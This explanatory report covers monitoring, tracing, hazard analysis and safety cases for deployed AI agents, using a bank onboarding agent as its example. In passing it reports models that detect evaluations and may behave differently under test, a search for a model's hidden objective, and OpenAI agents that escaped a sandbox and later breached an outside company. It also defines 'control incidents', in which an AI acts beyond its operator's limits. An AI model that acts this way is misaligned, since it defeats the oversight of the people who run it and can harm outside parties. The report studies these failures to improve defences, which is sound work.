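# How monitoring and oversight controls for deployed AI systems are developed when the risks are new

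## What monitoring means for AI systems, and what is missing

AI monitoring is the practice of measuring an AI system in use, continuously or at intervals, to learn whether it behaves as intended. Organisations that deploy AI systems usually combine monitoring with other controls: they keep records of what the system did, restrict what it can access, and sometimes let outsiders examine it. Engineers have done all of this with ordinary software for decades. It is harder with systems built on large language models, which generate text and choose actions from patterns learned in very large amounts of data. Practitioners agree much less on what to measure in these systems and which results should cause concern.

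### The basic terms, in one example

A bank might use an agent to sign up new customers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment service. The bank's agent reads an applicant's passport scan and proof of address, checks the name against sanctions lists, and writes to the applicant if something is missing. It then opens the account, turns the applicant down or passes the case to a member of staff. The company that built the underlying model is the developer, and the bank, which uses it, is the deployer.

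Each time the agent does something, the software around it can write a log, a time-stamped record of one event, such as "10:42:07, sanctions search for applicant 4417, no match." A trace links the records of all the steps in one task, from the passport upload to the decision, and each step is called a span. A metric is a number computed over many events, such as the daily share of applications that the agent passes to staff.

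Observability is how well people can work out what happened inside a system from the records it produces, including when they have questions nobody anticipated. Suppose a bank's agent rejects an applicant, and she complains six weeks later. If the bank kept only daily metrics, it can tell her how many people the agent rejected on the day it turned her down, but not why she was one of them. Engineers have to build observability in. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that drafts shared formats for such records, states in its 2025 post *AI Agent Observability* that a system becomes observable only when code in its components emits traces, metrics and logs.

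Access control uses software to enforce rules about which data and tools a person or program may use. The bank might let its agent read sanctions lists and create accounts but deny it access to existing customers' balances. In an audit, someone who is not responsible for a system or organisation examines it against stated criteria. For example, an outside firm might select 200 rejected applications and compare each with the bank's written policy.

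### What ordinary software monitoring assumes

By 2008, software firms were converging on DevOps, which joins the building of software to the running of it and uses automated tests throughout (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). MLOps later brought automated monitoring to traditional machine learning, such as models that score card payments for fraud. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao and colleagues judge that these tools cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need.

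Comparing the agent with the web form it replaced makes the reasons clearer. The form gives the same output for the same input, so a tester who finds a fault can reproduce it, repair it and confirm the repair. It mostly fails in ways its programmers anticipated, such as a request timing out or the database refusing a connection, and the monitoring software counts the error codes. The form also has a specification, so if the rules exclude applicants under 18 and it lets one through, that is clearly a bug.

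The first thing missing is repeatability. NIST staff pointed out in early 2025 that an agent may produce different results when a user gives it exactly the same task twice. Large conventional systems also vary, but engineers usually try to remove that variation, whereas in a language model it is part of normal operation. The variation also makes incidents harder to investigate. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an article on a May 2026 NIST workshop, lists the difficulty of reproducing an AI incident among the problems participants raised.

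Monitoring for AI systems also cannot rely on known error states. When the agent accepts a forged utility bill, it returns a fluent summary and the account opens, with a normal response time and no error code. ExecutiveGov reports that the workshop participants made a similar point about security tools, which monitor networks, devices and user identities but may miss a change in a model's behaviour or an action the agent had no authority to take.

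Part of the specification can still be written as rules that software checks in the old way, such as "Never open an account on a confirmed sanctions match." But nobody can list every letter an applicant might send along with the right response to it, so much of the agent's work has no reference answer to compare against. Rao and colleagues report that correct labels for live cases are often late, expensive or nonexistent. The bank will learn about some of the fraudsters it let in months later, when the money is gone, but it may never learn about the honest applicants its agent turned away.

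Engineers traditionally use monitoring records to find and fix faults. With AI agents, according to OpenTelemetry, they also feed the records into tools that evaluate the quality of the agents' work.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Developers now commonly test models before release, and Rao and colleagues consider these tests valuable, but a small test can miss rare failures. Suppose the agent badly mishandles one application in 10,000, independently of the others, and the bank tries it on 500 before launch. The chance that the trial shows no such failure is (1 − 1/10,000)^500, or about 95%. After launch, at 2,000 applications a week, the failure would occur about once every five weeks on average.

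A larger trial would help with that if its cases resembled the real ones, but often they do not. Test authors include the situations they thought of, in a controlled setting, while real applicants bring their own documents and questions. A system's inputs or behaviour can also change over time in ways that make earlier test results unreliable, which is called drift. At the bank, drift could come from a new kind of identity card or from a model update that the developer shipped overnight. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, mostly measure a model on its own, but the bank runs a model connected to document readers, databases and cloud servers, any of which can alter the result.

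Rao and colleagues cite research in which models detected that they were being evaluated. This raises the suspicion, which does not arise with the web form, that they behave differently in tests than in use. The same passage lists problems that surfaced after release, including invented citations in court documents and an airline chatbot whose bad advice to a passenger left the airline liable. The earlier tests are still useful because they give the bank a baseline for noticing drift. Faults found in live use can also become new test cases.

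### What NIST found when it asked practitioners

The best evidence that established methods are lacking is the report by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Seven of its eight authors worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the eighth worked at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. They define monitoring broadly, as any measurement of a system after it is at least partly in operation, and they leave out society-wide questions such as how fast people adopt AI.

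CAISI held three online workshops in April and May 2025. The first two were by invitation, with 33 federal staff in one and 26 experts from universities, civil society and industry in the other. The third drew 157 people, including model hosts, deployers, outside evaluators and academics. Overall, about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. The organisers asked what people already monitored, what they would like to track even if they did not know how, and what stood in the way. The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting with 23 and finding the rest through citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme.

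The sorting produced six categories of monitoring. For each, the table gives NIST's question, an example from the bank, and a difficulty raised by the attendees or in the literature.

| Category | Question | At the bank | Reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of forged documents accepted | Good reference data are missing; drift is hard to detect |
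| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service? | Outages and response times | Logs lie scattered across distributed infrastructure |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | How often staff overrule the agent | Usage data reveal little about what users intend |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Tampering with uploaded files | Deceptive behaviour is hard to detect |
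| Compliance | Does it adhere to regulations and directives? | Whether every new account had its legal identity checks | The rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups lose access to accounts | Harm spread over thousands may be invisible in any single case |

Workshop attendees focused proportionally more on human factors than the papers did, and the papers focused more on security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be relatively underexplored, since that category also had the longest list of problems. Operational and compliance monitoring came up less in both the workshop discussion and the papers. For operations, this is plausibly because existing tools already handle outages and delays tolerably well, though we can't tell from the number of remarks alone.

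Many of the problems affect all six categories. The most basic is a lack of trusted standards. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one attendee said, and another did not know what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. Attendees wanted baselines, and thresholds of deviation that would trigger a review. If the share of applications that the bank's agent refers to staff falls from 12% to 7% in a month, the agent could have improved, or it could have started approving applications it should refer. No accepted guideline sets the figure at which the bank should investigate. The bank cannot simply borrow a metric from a hospital or a law firm, because which measures are useful depends heavily on how the system is used. Some attendees said this variety also prevents them from building common monitoring platforms.

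More detailed records would help, but they contain private information such as passports and home addresses. Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to study patterns across many conversations with its models, and Clio's developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Several workshop attendees had been unable to solve the same problem.

Each party sees only part of the system. The bank sees its applications but not the data that went into the model. The developer knows the model but not how customers use it, unless a deployer watches and passes the information on, which privacy commitments may forbid. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise that shows how much access matters. Teams had to find a model's hidden objective, and success depended heavily on having samples of the training data. The team without them failed. Information about accidents is also poorly shared. Incident databases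 each apply their own criteria, there is no central body to report to, and attendees complained that collection relies on incidents that reach the news.

The pace of releases and the cost of monitoring make this worse. Vendors add features faster than deployers can check them against policy, and human reviewers cannot keep up with live systems at scale. Some organisations therefore use one language model to grade another's output, and attendees asked how to combine this with human review. Long agent tasks are especially expensive to monitor. Baker and colleagues, in a 2025 paper on reasoning models that Rao and colleagues quote, use the term "monitorability tax" for the slightly weaker model or higher running costs that a developer may have to accept to keep its agents open to monitoring. Qualified staff are scarce, and one attendee warned that an organisation without them could develop blind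 spots and become overconfident.

Firms also have little reason to improve their monitoring. Customers may not pay extra for it, and a company that reports its own incidents takes a risk for little benefit. Attendees also raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people use it for control. For example, a bank that rewards managers for a low referral rate will probably get one, whether or not its decisions are good.

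The remaining open questions are surprisingly basic. They include who is responsible for monitoring, who has to repair what it finds, whether riskier uses should get more of it, and "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Someone also asked how monitoring differs from an audit. Under the definitions above, the bank monitors its own agent from day to day, while an auditor independent of the bank applies stated criteria, but the field had not settled on an answer.

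The report has weaknesses as evidence. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes and are only near-verbatim. They are also anonymous, so readers cannot tell how much deployment experience is behind a complaint. The three attendance figures add up to 216, but the report also refers to over 250 participants. The literature search started from a handful of papers on post-deployment monitoring, which may have biased it towards writers who already thought the field deficient. It stopped at June 2025, before much of the recent experience with agents. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that useful methods may exist in research that goes by other names.

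The report describes problems but does not test any methods. It is good evidence that practitioners in 2025 lacked methods they agreed on and trusted, but it has no data on whether a particular drift detector works.

### What is old and what is new

AI monitoring has precedents. NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced the study, describes quality monitoring of digital systems as an established idea, especially in cybersecurity, but calls the AI part of it fragmented. Logs, alerts, access rules and audits are old components. AI monitoring still lacks agreement on which behaviours of a system to measure, which metric to use, and what value should require someone to act. A bank can write 99.9% availability into a contract and both parties will know how to compute it, but there is no such figure for sound judgement about applicants.

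The US government's guidance from the autumn of 2026 has the same mixture. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and may also apply to deployers. Much of it is existing cybersecurity advice with cross-references to the older rulebooks. One example is the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its task requires.

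The definition of an incident is new, however. In what NIST, NSA and CISA call a control incident, an AI system takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and these compromise the limits the operator set. The AI system is the source of the incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. It would be a control incident if the bank's agent began to move money between accounts without being told to. The agencies ask each organisation to establish its own severity scoring, and they list incident severity scores among the areas for future work.

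NIST's older guide to incident response is also up for revision. It describes a four-phase cycle that runs from preparation through detection and containment to the review afterwards. A speaker's abstract that NIST (2026) published for its May workshop argues that each phase needs rethinking when a model or an agent is involved. Responders would have to collect new material in advance, such as prompt logs and baselines for drift. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the November notice of the workshop's findings, reports more than 400 participants ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI). MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* quotes the resulting report's warning that response cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. NIST also plans to examine how monitoring and logging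 should change for AI and could then update its log-management guidance, but MeriTalk found no deadlines in the plan. Gauci (2026), in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production*, points out that the EU's AI Act already contains binding duties to monitor high-risk systems, although validated methods for doing so do not yet exist.

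## Deciding what to watch before the failures are known

A bank that plans to launch its onboarding agent in the spring cannot wait for researchers to validate monitoring methods. It has to choose what to record, and what should prompt someone to act, while it is still guessing how the agent will fail. No accepted standard lays down a procedure, but safety engineers and AI developers have published most of the pieces of one. Put together, they come to six steps:

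1. Borrow a template from a neighbouring field, such as aviation safety or cybersecurity.
2. List the harms the system could cause and how each could come about.
3. Name an observable sign for each harm.
4. Set a threshold for each sign, and decide who does what when the sign crosses it.
5. Release the system to a few users first.
6. Revise the list after every surprise.

The obvious template for the bank is its existing supervision of human clerks, in which a second person re-checks a sample of their files. This transfers well, but the bank also needs to look for patterns across files as well as errors within each one, because a single model may make the same mistake for every branch on the same morning, while clerks make different mistakes from one another.

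### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described what he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but do not know what needs changing. By the time its harms are plain, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, attributes the late loss of control to groups that have grown up around the technology and want it to continue.

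Collingridge was writing about whole technologies, but the same problem can arise in a single deployment. In the first month, the bank can change its agent in an afternoon, and the staff who used to open accounts by hand are still there. Two years later, those staff have other jobs, three other systems read the agent's output, and the marketing department has promised customers an account in ten minutes. The bank may not discover until then that the agent mishandles applicants with two surnames.

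Collingridge's remedy was to worry less about prediction and to prefer decisions that people can later reverse or correct. For monitoring, this is a reason to build in record-keeping before launch, because tracing added later can't capture what the system has already done. The bank can find the applicants with two surnames whom it wrongly rejected in the first year only if it kept their applications and the agent's reasons.

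In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) use the example of a client-onboarding agent and consider it impractical to keep a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool use. A sensible early choice is to favour facts that are cheap to store and impossible to reconstruct later, such as which version of the model ran, which tools it called and what data it read.

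### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis works backwards from the losses an organisation wants to avoid. The older techniques divide a system into components, estimate how often each one fails and combine the estimates. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, object that accidents also happen when every component meets its requirements. On the Mars Polar Lander, for example, the unfolding of the legs produced false signals in the landing sensors. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. The sensors were expected to produce these false signals, but nobody had included them in the software requirements.

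Their alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), focuses on who or what gives commands in a system and what information comes back. Thomas (2019) teaches it in four steps. Analysts first name losses and hazards, which for the bank might include a money launderer getting an account or an honest applicant failing to get one. They then draw the control structure, in which the compliance department sets policy, the product team configures the agent, the agent sends commands to the account system, and staff handle the cases it refers.

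Next they ask how each command could be unsafe. "Open the account" is unsafe if the agent gives it for someone with a forged passport, fails to give it for someone who qualifies, or gives it before the sanctions search has come back. An action that takes time can also stop too soon, as when a search covers only some of the lists. Finally, the analysts ask what could lead to each unsafe command. For example, the sanctions service might time out and the agent might treat the empty reply as "no match". The bank can then watch for accounts opened with no search result on file.

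The analysis also identifies the assumptions a design depends on, which Leveson and Thomas recommend monitoring. Their example is the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany. The safety arrangements depended on the assumptions that two air traffic controllers would be on duty, that pilots would obey the on-board collision-avoidance system if it contradicted the controller, and that airlines trained them to do so. The control centre had been breaking the staffing assumption at night for a while, and the airline had not trained its pilots that way for a long time, but apparently nobody was responsible for checking.

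Leveson and Thomas want a written record of how and when to check each assumption, and what to do if it no longer holds. Some checks can wait for a particular event, which they call a signpost. For example, the bank could re-test how its agent reads passports whenever a country issues a new design or the developer ships a new model. This partly answers the attendee at NIST's workshops who asked whether continuous monitoring has to be continuous.

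Researchers have begun to use STPA on AI systems. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied it to a class of tools that use language models to help write hazard analyses. The analysis found hazards in the tools' record-keeping, including a model call that never reaches the log.

STPA cannot create agreement about what counts as a loss. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used it where people already agree, for example that an aircraft that could crash is unsafe. Bank staff may well disagree about whether turning down a freelancer with an irregular income is a harm or sound policy. Claims about the method's thoroughness also call for some caution. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older techniques found and many more, but Leveson invented the method. A bank with a longer list of causes also still has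 to choose which ten to watch.

### Threat modelling

Threat modelling usually starts from people who might want to do harm and asks what they are after, what resources they have and how they might proceed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, describes it as the basis for both choosing and testing safeguards, since knowing an attacker's resources helps to identify which safeguards that attacker could get around. Its members apply it mainly to weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour by the AI itself. The bank's list would cover more ordinary threats, such as a fraud ring submitting forged documents in bulk. The sign to watch for would be a cluster of applications from one device or address.

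A list of attackers leaves out harm that nobody intended. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a calendar agent with only three tools, for listing events, changing them and sending email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, and its email to colleagues discloses the appointment. Doshi and colleagues would catch the problem with an adapted form of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts identify what each affected person values (here, privacy), define a corresponding loss, and look for behaviour that could cause it.

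Organisations also tend to leave out risks they cannot yet measure. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a dangerous capability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Long-range autonomy did not qualify, and OpenAI put it in a research category for which it was still working on threat models. Fifteen months later, the company reported unexpected failures in a model it had trained for long tasks. Requiring a risk to be measurable keeps a monitoring programme manageable, but the newest risks are the most likely to be excluded.

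### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. For AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed changing the argument as systems improve. A developer could argue that a weak model cannot cause a catastrophe. For a stronger model, the developer would have to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its dangerous capabilities.

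The bank's case might begin with the claim that its agent never opens accounts for people on sanctions lists. The bank would support this claim with the rule that blocks an account from being opened until a search is complete, and with the results of trials and regular re-checks. Writing out the case is useful because a claim with no evidence often points to something the bank should be monitoring. But the case covers only the hazards its writers thought of, and they usually want the system to go ahead.

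The method is also immature. *Safety cases for frontier AI* called it early-stage in 2024. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines are of limited help to the bank because, as The Indian Express noted, they cover only this kind of training and not deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, though a company can introduce them well before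 they are as rigorous as an aircraft maker's.

### From harms to thresholds at the bank

The table lists six harms that these methods would plausibly identify. The thresholds are invented, and a real bank would set its own from trial data.

| Harm | Sign | Data needed | Threshold | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sanctioned person gets an account | An account opens with no clear search result on file | Trace linking each search to each account | One case | Software freezes the account; duty compliance officer reviews it within the hour |
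| Forged documents get through | A specialist finds a forgery among approved files | Original images for a random 200 approvals a week | One forgery | Fraud team looks for similar files |
| Honest applicants lose out | Staff who decide rejected cases afresh, without seeing the agent's reasons, would accept them | Full application; agent's decision and reasons | More than 5 in 100 | Onboarding manager and compliance |
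| Hard cases stop reaching staff | The share of referrals shifts | Weekly counts of each outcome; model version | Below 10% or above 14% | Product team reads a sample of traces |
| One applicant's data reach another | A letter contains details from a different file | Letter, recipient, source of each detail | One case | Software holds the letter; privacy officer reviews it |
| The agent exceeds its task | It requests a tool or record outside its permissions | Log of requests, including refused ones | One request | Security staff on call, who may suspend the agent |

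Where a single case is serious and software can recognise it, the threshold can be one case. The threshold for the referral share has to allow for chance variation. Suppose the agent normally refers 12% of 2,000 weekly applications, and the cases are independent. The weekly share would then have a standard deviation of √(0.12 × 0.88 / 2,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so it would fall outside the 10–14% band by chance only once every few years. A fall to 7% would almost certainly be a real change, but the figure alone would not explain it, so the response is to read traces.

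The forgery check is weaker than it looks. If 1% of approvals rest on forged documents, a random weekly sample of 200 will include at least one of them in about 87% of weeks. If the rate is 0.1%, that drops to about 18%. The specialist also has to recognise the forgery when it appears in the sample.

The last column deserves as much thought as the others. Leveson and Thomas warn that detection achieves nothing without a management process that acts on it, and that people under pressure tend to explain away unwelcome warnings. They advise writing the response in advance and, where necessary, making someone outside the project responsible for it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes such a rule. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If a critical security boundary appears to be at stake,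 responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

### Small releases and revisions

The bank's table will miss some failures, however carefully the bank fills it in. A small release is a relatively low-risk way to find them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model for long tasks exposed failures that earlier tests had not captured. The company paused access, wrote new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low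 severity. This evidence is limited because OpenAI was assessing its own safeguards on situations it already knew about. Even so, the company could run this test only because it had kept a record of the original failures.

Small releases make percentages less useful. With 100 applications a week, the standard deviation of the bank's referral share rises to about 3 points, and a fall from 12% to 7% could easily be due to chance. During the trial, staff would learn more from reading the files one by one.

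After a surprise, an organization should review its list of assumptions as well as repair the fault. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company that had classed a catalyst as inert in the 1970s. The catalyst's composition and manufacture changed over the years, and the company had two explosions connected with it. Engineers designing a new plant still treated the catalyst as inert, and that plant later had a serious accident too. If a new type of forged utility bill fools the bank's agent, the bank should fix the document check and ask why the forgery was not on its list.

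### Risk tiering

The bank could not afford to treat every agent it runs this way. Under risk tiering, an organisation monitors uses more heavily where failure would do more harm. Srikumar and Nguyen give an agent that summarises meeting notes as an example of one that needs less attention. They recommend that companies start now, without waiting for industry-wide formats, and complain that companies currently choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets.

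The onboarding agent belongs in the top tier. It handles passports and decides who gets access to banking, and the bank may never recover money that a fraudster has moved. It should have full traces, a check on every account opening and someone on call. If a meeting-notes agent shows its summary only to the person who asked for it, the bank could only need to log the model version and error counts, provide a button for reporting bad summaries, and occasionally review a few summaries.

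However, it is safer to assign an agent's tier by what it can read and where it can send that information than by how harmless its task sounds. Many organisations would have put the calendar agent in the lowest tier because its task sounds harmless. If the meeting-notes agent emails its summaries to everyone invited, and one meeting discussed a colleague's dismissal, the bank needs a check on who receives what.

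Lower tiers often rely on sampling, which Srikumar and Nguyen recommend, citing network monitoring, where engineers may log one data packet in 1,000. Sampling works for measuring traffic but is nearly useless for finding rare failures. If an agent fails badly in one task out of 10,000 and the bank keeps one trace in 1,000, it will record on average one such failure per ten million tasks, or about one every 96 years at 2,000 tasks a week. In Srikumar and Nguyen's other example, which avoids this problem at least in principle, Anthropic runs a light check on all traffic and reserves heavier analysis for what the check flags. This cut the computing overhead of one safeguard from 23% to about 1%.

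Risk tiers are forecasts of where harm will occur, so they need revising like the rest of the plan. Help Net Security reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI extended its monitoring beyond the internal uses it had classed as high-risk, to cover more activity in which models use tools.

### Constraining agents or monitoring them

Some critics think that monitoring is the wrong approach and that organisations should instead restrict what agents can do, using measures such as sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and hard limits on tools. Doshi and colleagues argue that a second model screening the calendar agent's emails might not recognise that an appointment is sensitive, and that a persistent attacker needs to get past it only once. They propose separate software that intercepts every tool call and blocks any that would send private data to someone not entitled to it. In a mathematical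 model of the calendar agent, an automated search quickly found leaks without this safeguard and none with it, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is a stronger result than a screening model can offer, but it holds for a simplified agent and depends on correct labels for which data are private.

Srikumar and Nguyen accept that constraints matter but reply that they work only for predicted failures and that monitoring exists for the rest. This is only partly right, because a broad constraint also stops failures that nobody foresaw. If the bank's agent has no tool for moving money, it cannot move any, whatever has gone wrong. The better argument for monitoring is that an agent can fail while doing something it is allowed to do. An onboarding agent has to be able to turn people down, so no permission rule will prevent it from turning down the wrong ones. Constraints can also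 be faulty. After its agents escaped a sandbox in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models.

The great advantage of constraints is that they act before the harm. Monitoring prevents harm only if people or software can notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the system in time. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. A faster monitor would have shortened that exposure but might not have prevented it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a case that left more time to respond. OpenAI replayed the records of the July escape through its new monitoring system, which alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. In the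 original incident, the agents did not breach the outside company's systems until more than 30 hours after that point. Under the half-hour rule for pausing, the team would have had more than a day to spare. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with this incident in mind, and a replay can't test whether a tired responder would have believed the alert.

Leveson and Thomas prioritize enforcing safety through design and use monitoring to catch the cases where the design fails. At the bank, that means blocking an account until the sanctions search is complete and holding a letter that contains someone else's details, because the bank cannot recall a letter once it is sent. The bank has more time to catch a wrongful rejection, since it can still write to the applicant and open the account if a re-check finds the mistake a week later.

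## Recording what an AI system did

A bank can re-check a rejected application only if it still has a record of what its AI agent read and did. People working in computer security faced the same problem when audit logs were new, and the format engineers use to record AI agents still draws heavily on those early logs.

### From billing records to traces

Mainframe computers in the 1970s wrote a record for each job, with the user's name, the start and finish times, the processor time and the files the job opened. Their owners wanted these records mostly for billing. In *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance*, a 1980 report for a government client, the security consultant James Anderson proposed using them to catch misuse. There were too many records for a security officer to read by hand, so Anderson wanted programs to work out each user's normal pattern, such as the usual hours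 and number of files, and report only the exceptions. He also warned that someone with enough control over a machine might leave no record.

Dorothy Denning's 1987 paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* gave the record a fixed form with six fields: who acted, the action, the object of the action, any error, the resources used and the time. In her example, a user called Smith tries to copy a game into a system library. This produces three records, one for running the copy program, one for reading the game and one for the attempt to write it, which the system refuses. Software can compare such records with a statistical profile of Smith's habits. The format has no field linking the three records to a single command, although the name and the times make the link easy to guess.

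Guessing became much harder once one web request could pass through hundreds of machines, each handling thousands of other requests. In 2010 Google engineers described a tracing system called Dapper, in which every request carried an identifier and every step recorded which earlier step had called it. They found that tracing every request slowed web searches by about 16%, so they kept roughly one trace in 1,024. That was enough to find slow services, but it would not help a bank explain its decision about a particular applicant.

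Engineers also needed shared formats, because large services combine software from many suppliers and a trace breaks off where one supplier's records are incompatible with the next one's. AI monitoring had a similar compatibility problem. In 2023 and early 2024, several makers of monitoring tools invented their own field names for language-model calls, and a group formed within OpenTelemetry to agree on common ones. Mismatches are easy to overlook because a dashboard that searches for the wrong field name will show zeros rather than an error.

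### An agent trace, field by field

OpenTelemetry calls its agreed field names semantic conventions. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a separate span for each model call and each tool call, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds a span for the agent's whole run. The table shows the main fields, with invented values for the bank's onboarding agent.

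| Field | Value at the bank | How firmly OpenTelemetry asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Tool call | Required |
| Model requested, and model that answered | A general model name, then an exact version | Requested: required if available. Answered: recommended |
| Tokens (word fragments) read and written by the model | 6,200 and 310 | Recommended |
| Tool name | Sanctions search | Recommended |
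| Tool arguments | Applicant's name and date of birth | Only if the user opts in |
| Tool result | No match | Only if the user opts in |
| Agent's ID, name and version | Onboarding agent, version 2.3 | Required if available |
| Conversation ID | Application 4417 | Required if available |
| Error type | Timeout | Required if the step failed |
| Trace ID and parent step | Called by the agent's run for application 4417 | Part of OpenTelemetry tracing in general |

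Denning's six fields are still recognisable here, with token counts instead of processor time. The link to the parent step is the most important addition.

The model name in a request can differ from the one in the response, because a bank may request a model by a general name and receive whichever exact version the developer currently runs. The bank needs the name in the response to spot an update, but OpenTelemetry only recommends recording it. OpenTelemetry also warns that the recorded provider may differ from the real one, because several companies offer their models through the same interface.

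The opt-in fields matter even more, because with default settings the trace for application 4417 would show that the agent ran a sanctions search and how long it took, but not the name it searched for or the reply. The bank could tell from this trace that the search service had slowed down, but it would not help the bank answer a complaint from an applicant whose name the agent had misspelled.

OpenTelemetry still marks all the AI-specific fields as "Development", which means they may change. In these tables, it marks only the error type and the server's address and port as stable, and none of these is specific to AI. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the model provider field in 1.37. OpenTelemetry advises makers of existing recording tools that use version 1.36 or earlier to keep that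 version as the default, so a company may well have both old and new names in its records.

OpenTelemetry moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could develop at their own pace, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). The conventions had no official release there by 21 August. Their old home page, OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now contains only a notice of the move.

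Companies are adopting the format anyway, though not always uniformly. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic started a public beta in October that lets customers export traces to the monitoring tools they already use. Cloudflare says the fields in its gateway, which passes requests to AI models, follow the conventions, but the gateway's documentation, *OpenTelemetry*, lists the provider under a different field name from OpenTelemetry's. A bank that plans to compare this year's traces with next year's should store the format version with each record.

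Developers also have to write the software that produces the records, which takes substantial engineering time for each new framework (the ready-made software on which developers build agents), according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work. The agents propose a plan and write the code, a tool checks the resulting records against the conventions, and engineers review both the plan and the code. A format check can only examine records that exist, so the engineers still need to look for actions that left no record.

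### A customer charged twice

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to take orders, and a customer complains that she paid £80 twice. The shop's log shows two requests to charge her card, 41 seconds apart. She may have bought two things, the agent may have sent the same request twice, or two agents may have charged her for the same order. If the shop switched on more detailed logging, it could collect hundreds of lines in a minute the next time this happened, most of them about other customers, and still not learn which explanation was right.

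A trace of the order settles it:

| Step | Called by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The agent starts work on order 881 |
| 2 | 1 | The model requests a charge of £80 |
| 3 | 1 | The charge tool runs for order 881 and times out |
| 4 | 1 | The model requests the charge again |
| 5 | 1 | The charge tool runs for order 881 and succeeds |

The agent treated the timeout as a failed payment, although the money had already left the customer's account. The shop can prevent a repeat by sending the order number with each charge and having the payment company reject duplicates. If step 5 had instead come from a second agent, which the first had asked to finish the order, the amounts and times would be the same and only the "called by" column would differ. The shop would then need to change how its agents hand work to each other.

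Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry stopped recording each message as a separate event because long conversations produced many small events that engineers found hard to search and connect. The project now records the messages on the span itself or in a single event for the whole model call.

This trace also depends on the opt-in fields, because the order number is one of the tool's arguments. Even with those fields on, the shop's own records cannot show that the first charge went through. The tool returned nothing to the agent before the timeout, so the shop has to ask the payment company.

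### Who authorised the agent, and within what limits

Suppose the same agent later refunds a customer £900. The trace shows the refund but not whether the agent was allowed to make it. OpenTelemetry's agent fields record an agent's ID, name, version and a free-text description, but not who authorised it or within what limits. Older logs often didn't need this information, because the person named in the record was usually acting on their own behalf. An agent, however, may use its own account to carry out a customer's request under a limit that a manager set months ago.

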